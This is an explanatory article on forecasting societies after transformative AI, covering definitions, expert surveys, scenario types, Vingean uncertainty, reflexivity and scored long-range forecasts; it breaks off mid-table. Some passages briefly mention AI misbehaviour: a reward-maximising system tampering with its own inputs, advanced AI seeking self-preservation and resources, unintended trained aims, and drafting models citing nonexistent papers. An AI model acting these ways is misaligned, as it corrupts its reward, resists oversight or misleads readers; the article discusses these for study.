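# Forecasting societies after transformative AI, and checking such forecasts for bias

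## What is being forecast, and what forecasts, scenarios and plans each claim

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Farming led wandering bands to settle in villages and later gave rise to states. Industry moved most people in rich countries off the land and into cities, firms and wage work. Economists, historians, professional forecasters and AI researchers have tried to work out what another change of that size would bring, including who would work, who would own things and whether humans would still be in charge. They use anything from formal growth models to detailed stories, and many of them care a great deal about the answer.

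The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted a term for the AI developments that would matter most, and Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, supplied it with two definitions. The short one is the comparison with the two revolutions. The longer one lists three kinds of AI, any of which would count:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size.
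- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to drive such a transition itself.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "superintelligence". AGI usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Transformative AI need not be either. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could change the world even if it were very bad at most other jobs.

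The threshold is the point or period at which AI becomes transformative, and Karnofsky's two definitions can put it at different dates. Under the short definition, a society crosses the threshold when it changes. Under the longer one, it is enough that machines *could* do most jobs at the same cost as human workers, even if nobody has lost a job yet. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one too, but neither strictly implies the other. The short definition is the better guide for forecasting societies because those forecasts are about social change.

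This definition is also the vaguer one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Some forecasters use a number instead, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because people also use the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" for much smaller changes.

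In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, a leading AI company, was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents working alone at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR had them design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon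 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Capability, deployment and social transformation

All of those figures concern what AI can do, or what it does inside the companies that make it, rather than its effects on society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability, deployment and social transformation, which forecasters often conflate. A capability exists once a single system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. Social transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

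Sarma and colleagues find that most forecasting methods focus mainly on capability, and fewer focus directly on deployment or social transformation. Computer scientists typically forecast what machines will be able to do, and economists forecast effects on the economy. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

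Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the RAND text. Human researchers directed the work, revised the drafts, and checked the citations after finding that the models sometimes cited papers that did not exist or overstated the certainty of a source's claims. The text synthesizes published work and contains no new data, so its finding about methods should be read as an interpretation of the literature.

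The three stages can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with the speed of software, citing ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the number of users measures deployment, while the electrical lag ran from first adoption to higher output. ChatGPT's quick uptake is good evidence that deployment can be fast, but rather weak evidence that firms and jobs will be reorganised quickly too.

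Expert surveys don't directly measure the gap between AI capability and deployment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (roughly, machines that outperform humans at every task) was 2047. For "full automation of labour" it was 2116. In one place, Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time economic deployment takes, and in another they list the same 69-year difference as an effect of how the question was worded. If the wording produced the difference, it isn't evidence of how long deployment takes.

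In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about AI progress and its economic effects separately. They surveyed academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of high accuracy, and members of the public. Each respondent read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with a warning that these covered capability and not adoption. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario, then forecast the US economy under it. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would progress. Even a perfect forecast of capability would therefore leave much of the disagreement about society unresolved.

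### One question in five forms

People use quite different kinds of statement to answer the question of who earns income when machines do nearly all work. The differences are easy to miss because the sentences look alike. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of statement | What it is | The income question in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that events can show to be right or wrong | In 2060, wages will make up less than a tenth of US national income. |
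| Conditional forecast | A forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens | If machines do nearly all work by 2060, wages will make up less than a tenth of US national income that year. |
| Scenario | A described course of events that is possible and coherent, whether or not anyone thinks it likely | By 2060 machines do nearly all work. A few thousand families own most of the machines, and everyone else lives on state pensions. |
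| Baseline scenario | The simplest scenario that follows from the stated assumptions, used as a starting point for variations | Machines do nearly all work, and the laws on property, tax and inheritance stay as they are. Most income goes to the owners of machines, land and shares. |
| Normative scenario | A scenario of what its authors want to happen, written to guide action | In 2035 Congress puts part of every large firm's shares into a public fund. By 2060 machines do nearly all work, and the fund pays each citizen an equal dividend. |

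A forecast that wages will make up a third of national income in 2060 is wrong if they don't, however good the reasoning looked. Forecasts that give probabilities are harder to check. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and neither its arrival nor its absence by 2036 would refute that figure. Checking whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time requires many such forecasts by the same person or method.

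A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition comes true. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the economy to stay fairly close to its historical trends when no condition was set. They also gave forecasts for 2050 that assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. In that case, they expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year, the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth, and the labour-force participation rate (the share of adults who work or look for work) to fall from 62% to 55%. If AI progress by 2030 turns out to be moderate, nobody will be able to check whether these conditional forecasts were right.

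These economists were considering a world in which machines *can* do most tasks. In their answers, more than half of adults are still in the labour force twenty years later, which is some way from machines doing nearly all work, and growth is 3.5%, far short of a tenfold acceleration. The survey is good evidence of what economists think very capable AI would do to the economy, but much weaker evidence about income under full automation, because most respondents evidently didn't think full automation would follow.

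Conditional forecasts are still useful because they can inform decisions. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance gives little idea of whether any particular action would change that chance, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Two conditional forecasts, one with a tax on machine owners and one without, would at least address whether to adopt the tax. Many forecasts that look unconditional also depend on a condition. The RAND analysis, for example, largely assumes that investment and progress in AI will continue, and mostly sets aside the possibility of a long stagnation.

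Scenarios have to be tested differently from forecasts, because a scenario's writer does not claim that the events will occur. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations' panel on climate science, describes scenarios as plausible accounts of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions, and says they are neither predictions nor forecasts. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) uses the term more broadly. It sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target, so it counts some predictions as scenarios. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it keeps clear what would count as a mistake.

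A scenario can fail by being incoherent. Suppose that wages vanish, the state pays out nothing, a few families own everything, and yet ordinary households buy more each year. The writer has to explain where the households get the money, and if there is no explanation, the scenario could not happen. A scenario can also be coherent but useless. "Some people will be richer than others" fits almost any future and helps nobody prepare for one. On the RAND account, planners should want scenarios that are plausible, have serious consequences and require preparation.

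A baseline scenario can go wrong in the same ways, and readers also tend to mistake the simplest case for the most likely one. The baseline in the table holds the law fixed, which makes the economics easier to follow. But a country where most voters had lost their wages would probably soon change its tax law. The baseline could be a poor forecast and still be useful, as long as people also ask what happens when the law changes.

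Normative scenarios are closer to plans. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) distinguish them from descriptive scenarios. They also distinguish forecasting from backcasting, in which the writer starts from a chosen future and works back to the steps that would lead there, and they note that hybrid forms are common. *AI 2040*, a recent normative scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes a "Citizen's Dividend". Its writers call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

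The plan isn't necessarily bad just because nobody sets up the dividend. It may be infeasible, perhaps because the owners can move their machines abroad or no legislature would pass the law. People could also carry it out and regret it, since an equal dividend might leave every household dependent on whoever controls the fund, with no wage to fall back on. Feasibility is partly a matter of fact, so forecasts can help assess it. Whether the result is desirable also depends on values, and no later event will settle that as the wage figures for 2060 would settle the forecast.

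In practice, people move between forecasts, scenarios and plans. Mother Jones reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, recently wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, now seems set to happen in 2027 after all. That is a forecast, and it can be checked once 2027 is over. Sarma and colleagues move from forecasts to plans. They recommend that planners treat AGI forecasts much as defence planners treat contingencies, and prepare for the serious ones without waiting for agreement on the odds. This is reasonable advice for planners, but forecasters should still be held to the dates or probabilities they gave.

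The slide from describing an outcome to predicting it is hardest to notice when the writer cares how things turn out. Someone who hopes for a citizens' dividend may begin by describing it, go on to show that it is possible, and end up thinking it likely. Psychologists call this desirability bias. The term also covers thinking an outcome less likely because one dreads it. A reader of the sentence "most people will live on a public dividend" therefore needs to find out what anyone can know about income after transformative AI, and whether the writer would have reached the same conclusion while hoping for a different one.

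## Why prediction is harder past the threshold

Wars, elections and new inventions would make it hard to forecast who will earn income in 2060 even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Several writers argue that transformative AI makes the task harder still, and a few conclude that it is hopeless. But their arguments apply to different forecasts. For example, an argument that nobody can name the inventions of 2060 may not weaken a claim about wages.

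### Minds greater than ours

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into this problem in his own fiction. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of submitting something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can simulate actions in their heads before trying them. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations much faster still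 would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from other animals.

A forecaster could get some idea of what a human-like mind that merely runs fast, which Vinge calls "weakly superhuman", would do by asking what people would achieve with a thousand years to think. A strongly superhuman mind would also think in a better way. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, sped up to do a thousand years of thinking, would arrive at any human insight. If the gap between strongly superhuman minds and humans is like the gap between humans and dogs, extra thinking time won't help the forecaster either.

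Even so, Vinge thought people could know something about what came next. For example, he predicted in his essay that a post-human world would still have plenty of uses for machines of roughly human ability. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In that exchange, Vinge (1998, *Singularity*) softened his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998, *Singularity*) found little to object to in this and thought the real dispute was about timing. Most people would grant that the world might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought this could happen within a few years.

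Chess shows how much a forecaster can know about a mind that is "less understandable". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to develop the idea of Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves unaided could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict the moves. But they knew that it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the more confident they could be that it would win.

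Yudkowsky then imagines a second player, RandomBlue. At each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about the next move for both players, yet should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer can forecast the result by knowing what a player is trying to do and how good it is at doing it, even without being able to predict any of its moves.

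What counts as "the result" is much less obvious for a whole society than for a game of chess. Chess has two players with opposite aims, rules that neither can change, and a short list of possible endings. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything the best chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. In politics, by contrast, a capable agent might do best by changing the rules.

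Even when the rules are fixed, the winner is harder to predict if all sides are skilled. If Deep Blue plays an exact copy of itself, an observer knows that both sides will play superbly to win but has little idea which one will. If hundreds of players can trade, merge and threaten one another, they may reach an outcome that none of them wanted, as countries do in an arms race. The chess reasoning applies most directly to a society in which one agent, or a bloc with a single aim, is far stronger than everyone else. The outcome is then roughly whatever that agent or bloc wants.

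When many rivals have similar strength, a forecaster can still look for things that most of them would want whatever their final aims. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists resources, speed and self-preservation among them. This supports a forecast that a society of advanced AI systems would seek a great deal of energy and computing power. But a forecaster can't infer from this who earns the income, because two societies could harvest energy equally well while one pays every citizen a dividend and the other pays nothing.

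The chess example also rests on the assumption that winning is possible. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can say today whether a superintelligence could cure all kinds of disease or make fusion power work. Extrapolations from present systems soon become very uncertain. Theory mostly supplies limits that matter little in practice. For example, no computer could search the whole tree of chess games and play provably perfect chess, but a program doesn't need to play perfectly to beat every human.

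### Actors who are not human

Social scientists have measured how many more hours people work when their pay rises, how much they save, and how they vote in a recession. These findings might not apply to machines, even ones no smarter than people, because an owner could copy a software worker along with its memories, pause it, or restore it from a backup.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that money, markets and other institutions developed among beings with human abilities and limits, and might not suit agents that can split, merge and multiply. Political theories also tend to assume that people are roughly equal and can hurt or help one another. One vote per person, for example, works partly because people can't copy themselves to gain more votes.

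After transformative AI, the measured numbers in social science would be less reliable than its general reasoning. Raising and training a human engineer takes more than twenty years, so when demand for engineers jumps, their pay can stay high for a long time. If a firm could copy an engineer in a minute, competition would push pay down towards the cost of running one more copy. Past estimates of how engineers' pay responds to demand would then be useless, but an economist could still predict the fall in pay using ordinary supply and demand. That reasoning also depends on assumptions, such as that agents are separate and have fairly settled aims, and it would be less reliable if agents merged or edited one another's goals.

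Hanson, a social scientist, has long argued that social science can help foresee how a new technology will break current trends. Many people think this is impossible, though they accept that one can project the trends or guess which technologies are coming. Hanson rejects the comparison of humans trying to understand future minds with goldfish trying to understand humans, because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and already have general theories of computation and language that cover minds quite unlike their own. He expects the future to become gradually harder to foresee, with no point beyond which nothing can be foreseen.

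His case is strongest for the technology he chose to study. An em would behave as a particular human would, so findings about human psychology should largely carry over, even though its owner could copy it like any other software. We can't assume that those findings would carry over to the superintelligent systems that Genewein and colleagues discuss. These systems might form huge collectives of near-identical agents that share everything they learn, or a market of very diverse specialists. Standard economics would help a lot in predicting how the specialists behave, but less in predicting a collective whose members never trade with each other.

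Lazar proposes a way to judge whether forecasters know enough to proceed. He defines a "technological horizon" that contains the possible worlds people can understand reasonably well from present AI and institutions. Transformative AI falls within it if it grows out of systems like today's and arrives in a world much like today's. He thinks both are likely, though he grants that experts disagree. The second condition is more useful for forecasting the year of arrival than later decades. Once AI has changed society as much as industrialization did, the world will, more or less by definition, no longer resemble today's.

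### Change that outruns correction

Forecasters can tolerate large errors if they have time to revise their forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available for AI adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by 2.5 and algorithms improve by 3, which multiply to roughly 11. They stress that each factor is uncertain. If the true growth were fivefold, a forecast based on tenfold growth would be too high by a factor of two after one year and by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, after ten. A forecaster who checks every year would correct the rate long before then, but may not have time to if ten years' worth of change happens in one.

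Feedback could magnify forecasting errors. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size (d*x*/d*t* = *rx*). If better AI speeds up AI research, growth could become hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate itself rises with *x*, as in d*x*/d*t* = *rx*². Starting from *x* = 1, the solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *rt*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.10 a year, *x* reaches 100 after 9.9 years. With *r* = 0.09, it reaches only about 9 in the same time. Nothing physical grows without limit, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically bend such curves into an S shape well before the infinite point. But they warn that accelerating and decelerating forces are hard to compare early on, when the forecast would be most useful.

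Sarma and colleagues argue that if AGI-level systems arrive in the late 2020s, officials may have to make the most important decisions before they have the evidence they need. Normally, they would watch how quickly AI tools spread through the economy, or how much AI research AI systems do, and adjust their plans.

This difficulty depends on change being that fast. Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine. Hanson objected that economic progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that vastly faster computers had not sped it up much. The point about computers has lost some force since 1998, because AI agents now do some of the research, whereas those computers did calculations for human researchers. Physical experiments may still slow progress, since an AI that thinks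 of a new biological mechanism in seconds has to wait for the cells to grow. Court cases and pension reforms also take years, at least while humans run them. So this difficulty probably affects forecasts of AI capability more than forecasts of law or family life.

Some long-range claims don't depend on how fast change happens. For example, a forecaster who thinks competition will eventually push wages down to the cost of running a machine could be right whether that takes two years or fifty.

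### Forecasts that change what they predict

Moore's Law began as an observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers then adopted it as a schedule. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that rate. The industry's association based its 1994 planning documents on the same trend.

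Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity and think it applies to AGI forecasts. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may speed up development by attracting money and talent, and may also alarm regulators. A forecast that it will arrive late may discourage investors or make governments complacent. They don't think these effects are necessarily bad, since a shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research and regulation. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to shared errors. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

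A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. Lazar points out that machine-learning systems have so far done less discriminatory harm than readers of the research might have feared, and credits researchers who warned about it early. That may well be right, but it's hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings, and anyone whose gloomy forecast fails can make the same claim.

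Accurate forecasts are still possible in principle, even when publishing them changes the outcome. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* for an event gives it an actual probability *f*(*p*). The forecast is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f* is continuous, at least one such value exists, because a continuous curve from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1 that stays between 0 and 1 must meet the diagonal somewhere. But it may meet the diagonal more than once. For example, investors who read a 10% forecast of full automation by 2040 might stay away, leaving the chance at 10%, whereas an 80% forecast might lead them to invest heavily and raise the chance to 80%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a forecaster whom everyone believes would partly determine the outcome by choosing which one to publish. In practice, nobody knows what *f* looks like for AI.

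Forecasts of bank runs and elections can also change the outcomes they predict, so reflexivity isn't peculiar to transformative AI. It hardly affects some forecasts, such as those based on the speed of light, which publishing a forecast won't change.

### Choices nobody has made yet

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but that people had some freedom to set its initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small nudge can matter a great deal, but it may not be clear which nudge is right.

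Forecasters routinely predict choices. An economist can guess, for example, that a government facing an election won't double income tax. Choices about what AI systems value are harder to predict, partly because they have so few precedents, and they could affect everything the systems later do. Deep Blue's programmers could foresee its victories at chess because they had built it to win. But if nobody has settled what advanced AI will aim at, or if training gives it an aim that nobody intended, knowing that it is highly competent won't help forecasters much in predicting the outcome.

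Genewein and colleagues give an example of how much a system's aim could matter. A system that maximises a reward signal might do so by tampering with its own inputs. A system built to seek knowledge should have no further reason to tamper once it understood the mechanism. It might also be more likely to cooperate, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up.

In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom suggested that forecasters work on the values directly, by asking what the people who build superintelligence will probably want and then working out how each plausible answer would affect the world. This seems a sensible way to divide the problem, although it assumes the builders will get what they intend. Competition might also narrow the real choices, if states that reject a powerful technology lose out to those that adopt it.

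The natural way to handle open choices is to make a conditional forecast for each option. But this quickly becomes unwieldy, since ten independent yes-or-no choices make 1,024 combinations, and someone has to judge which few matter most.

### One threshold or several

Genewein and colleagues suggest that society might go through a series of transformations, as breakthroughs arrive in one field after another, rather than cross the single threshold described so far. They offer this as a possibility, not a forecast. It could happen if AI keeps accelerating between AGI and superintelligence, which they say nobody can rule out. By AGI they mean a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology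 of 2010.

The threshold could still mark the first of these transformations, but "after transformative AI" would no longer describe a single condition. Suppose cheap AI takes over office work first. Plumbers and nurses might earn more than before, because people still need them and the economy is richer. Fifteen years later, capable robots arrive and those wages fall too. A forecast that wages will be a tenth of national income "after transformative AI" might be badly wrong at the first stage and right at the second, so forecasters would have to say which stage they mean.

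If the transformation came in several steps, forecasting might be easier, because people could see how their methods did on the first step before they tried the second, provided the gap between the two was long enough. But Lazar's condition that AI arrives in a world much like today's would be harder to meet, because each later step would begin in a world that the earlier ones had remade.

Some AI researchers object to a single threshold for a different reason. A system may write code like an expert but fail at elementary physical reasoning, so they argue that no single scale can measure progress toward AGI. Sarma and colleagues reply that "expert level at every task" is still a coherent target, but concede that a system ahead of humans in 80% of fields could be either close to that target or far from it. Defining the threshold by social change avoids having to average abilities, but it leaves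 open what counts as one change. Some historians treat steam and electricity as two industrial revolutions, while others treat them as stages of one, and future historians could disagree about AI in the same way.

### Looking back from an assumed future

*Proleptic Epistemology for Societal Impacts of AGI*, a 2026 paper from ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, goes further than any of these objections. It argues that forecasting, scenario analysis and risk assessment share a flaw that no refinement can repair. People who look forward from the present don't notice the conditions that are preparing a great change, because those conditions seem ordinary. The proposed alternative is to assume that some future state already exists and ask what about the present stands out in retrospect. ("Prolepsis" means treating a future event as if it had already happened.)

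The paper applies this to power structures, the need for human labour, popular sovereignty and political agency. According to the paper, forecasters treat each of these as a separate risk, but in retrospect they appear as stages of one trajectory that ends with rulers no longer needing the people they govern.

Someone still has to choose the future from which to look back, and that choice strongly affects which present trends seem significant. If one assumes rulers who don't need their subjects, automated factories, drones and falling union membership all look like steps on the way. If one assumes a generous citizens' dividend, state pensions and public investment funds look like steps towards that. Both histories would feel convincing, but neither exercise gives any reason to expect one future over the other. Calling present conditions "stages" of a trajectory implies where they lead, and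 that claim needs the same support as any forecast, even though the paper's stated aim is to diagnose the present without making predictions.

The exercise can still help find neglected questions. It resembles backcasting, except that the chosen end point may be one people dread. Someone who starts by imagining a state that doesn't need its citizens might ask how much present governments depend on theirs as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. Researchers could measure that dependence now and track it over time. If it fell, they could use that evidence about the present in an ordinary forecast.

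### Which claims remain

Few forecasts face every one of these difficulties.

| Source of difficulty | Claims it damages | Claims it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Minds greater than ours | Particular inventions, strategies and policies; the winner among equally capable rivals | That a dominant agent will reach a known, attainable goal; that agents with many different goals will seek energy and computing power |
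| Actors who are not human | Numbers measured on people, such as how pay responds to demand; rules that assume nobody can copy themselves | Reasoning from supply and demand, once someone has checked its assumptions; much of human psychology, if the actors are ems |
| Change that outruns correction | Dates, growth paths, and plans that rely on later revision | Claims about where a process ends, whatever its pace |
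| Reflexivity | Forecasts of things that their readers can speed up, slow down or prevent | Physical limits; forecasts that correctly allow for readers' reactions |
| Choices nobody has made yet | Unconditional forecasts of laws, ownership and the aims of AI systems | Conditional forecasts; outcomes common to all the likely choices |
| Several transformations | Any single description of society "after transformative AI" | Claims tied to a stated stage |

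## How well long-range forecasts have done

If the arguments so far are right, some claims about the distant future should hold up better than others. Checking this is slow because someone has to write down forecasts precise enough to score, and someone has to score them decades later.

### Bombs and borders

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to estimate the probabilities of events in world politics up to 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

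Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of whom had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons or their spread. Of the 34 participants in 1997, 11 had written about nuclear proliferation and nine about secession, civil war or border disputes. Both groups judged how likely 21 candidates, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, were to declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. On each topic, the researchers compared the specialists with the other participants, who were mostly highly educated generalists.

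The researchers used the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
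|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate columns show the score a forecaster would have received by always giving the events' actual frequency as the probability. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so beating that score is an achievement.

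Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than other forecasters, but did no better on borders. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. When specialists put a country's chances of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Everyone did worse at longer range, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

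Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a nuclear weapon is much better defined than the politics of changing a border. They also think the specialists may owe much of their success to a few well-chosen questions, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and whether it thought its existence was threatened. In 1997, one forecaster named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

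Those were the only three countries on the lists to acquire nuclear weapons, so the specialists' success at identifying them rests on very few cases. The researchers acknowledge the small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a coarse probability scale and a schedule that allowed only about a minute per country. They were surprised to find anything worth reporting. They had chosen things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Recoding a few disputed outcomes, such as whether the border between China and India had changed, made little difference to the comparison between specialists and others.

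They also extended the curves beyond 25 years and projected that, soon after the 50-year mark, forecasters would do no better on borders than someone who always answers 50%. The projection rests on only three time horizons, but it is a reason to doubt forecasts of the political map in 2080.

### How small risks add up

The forecasters had to give cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance that an event happens at any point in the period. Suppose the chance is *f* each year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *f*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *f*)^*T*. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. In Tetlock and colleagues' example, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, over a century. Adding up the yearly figures instead would give 100%,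 and averaging them would give 1%.

If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance in the first five years should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later answers too little, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number. The proliferation specialists' answers came closest to the constant-risk formula.

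The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, which made small risks hard to express. A forecaster who thought a country had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within five years had to answer zero. Forecasters gave that answer in 65% of all their judgments. But a 4% chance in each of five such periods amounts to a chance of about 18% over 25 years.

A constant yearly risk is a poor assumption for AI, which keeps improving. If the chance of crossing the threshold were 1% this year and doubled every year, the chance of crossing it within five years would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84), or about 28%, compared with about 5% if the yearly chance stayed at 1%.

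### Scoring old predictions

Most old predictions didn't come with probabilities, so researchers can only count how many came true. The result depends heavily on how they count.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions, whose accuracy depends on the measure used. The average score was 0.76 out of 1, 81% of the predictions were at least half right, and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and promising.

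Kott and Perconti dealt with vagueness by leaving out publications with too little technical detail, as well as statements such as "growing role of information". They gave partial credit to some of the rest. When an author had written that a weapon was possible if research went well, they removed the condition and scored the statement as a prediction that the weapon would exist. This could make a careful author look worse. But nobody lost marks for failing to foresee a technology that did appear, and a weapon counted as available even if no army had adopted it.

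Kott and Perconti's result looks far better than one they cite from Fye and colleagues (2013), who found that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead were successful. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies defined success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within six years for a forecast made 20 years ahead. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020, and it is easier to predict that something will be invented than to predict when.

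Accuracy also varied by subject. Predictions about sensing, computing and communications scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar split in forecasts from 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half of the others. This may be because forecasters in 1967 could already see computing getting steadily cheaper and better.

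In a rare test of social forecasts, researchers in 1981 predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. Thirteen of the predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so this is modest evidence of skill.

Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes his test of that objection. To avoid picking people who were famous for being right, he chose Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for entertaining science fiction. He commissioned Arb Research to score the predictions in their nonfiction, nearly all of which looked at least 30 years ahead.

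The table gives the share of clear-cut predictions that came true. The last column comes from subtracting the purely technological predictions from the total.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Technology's interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
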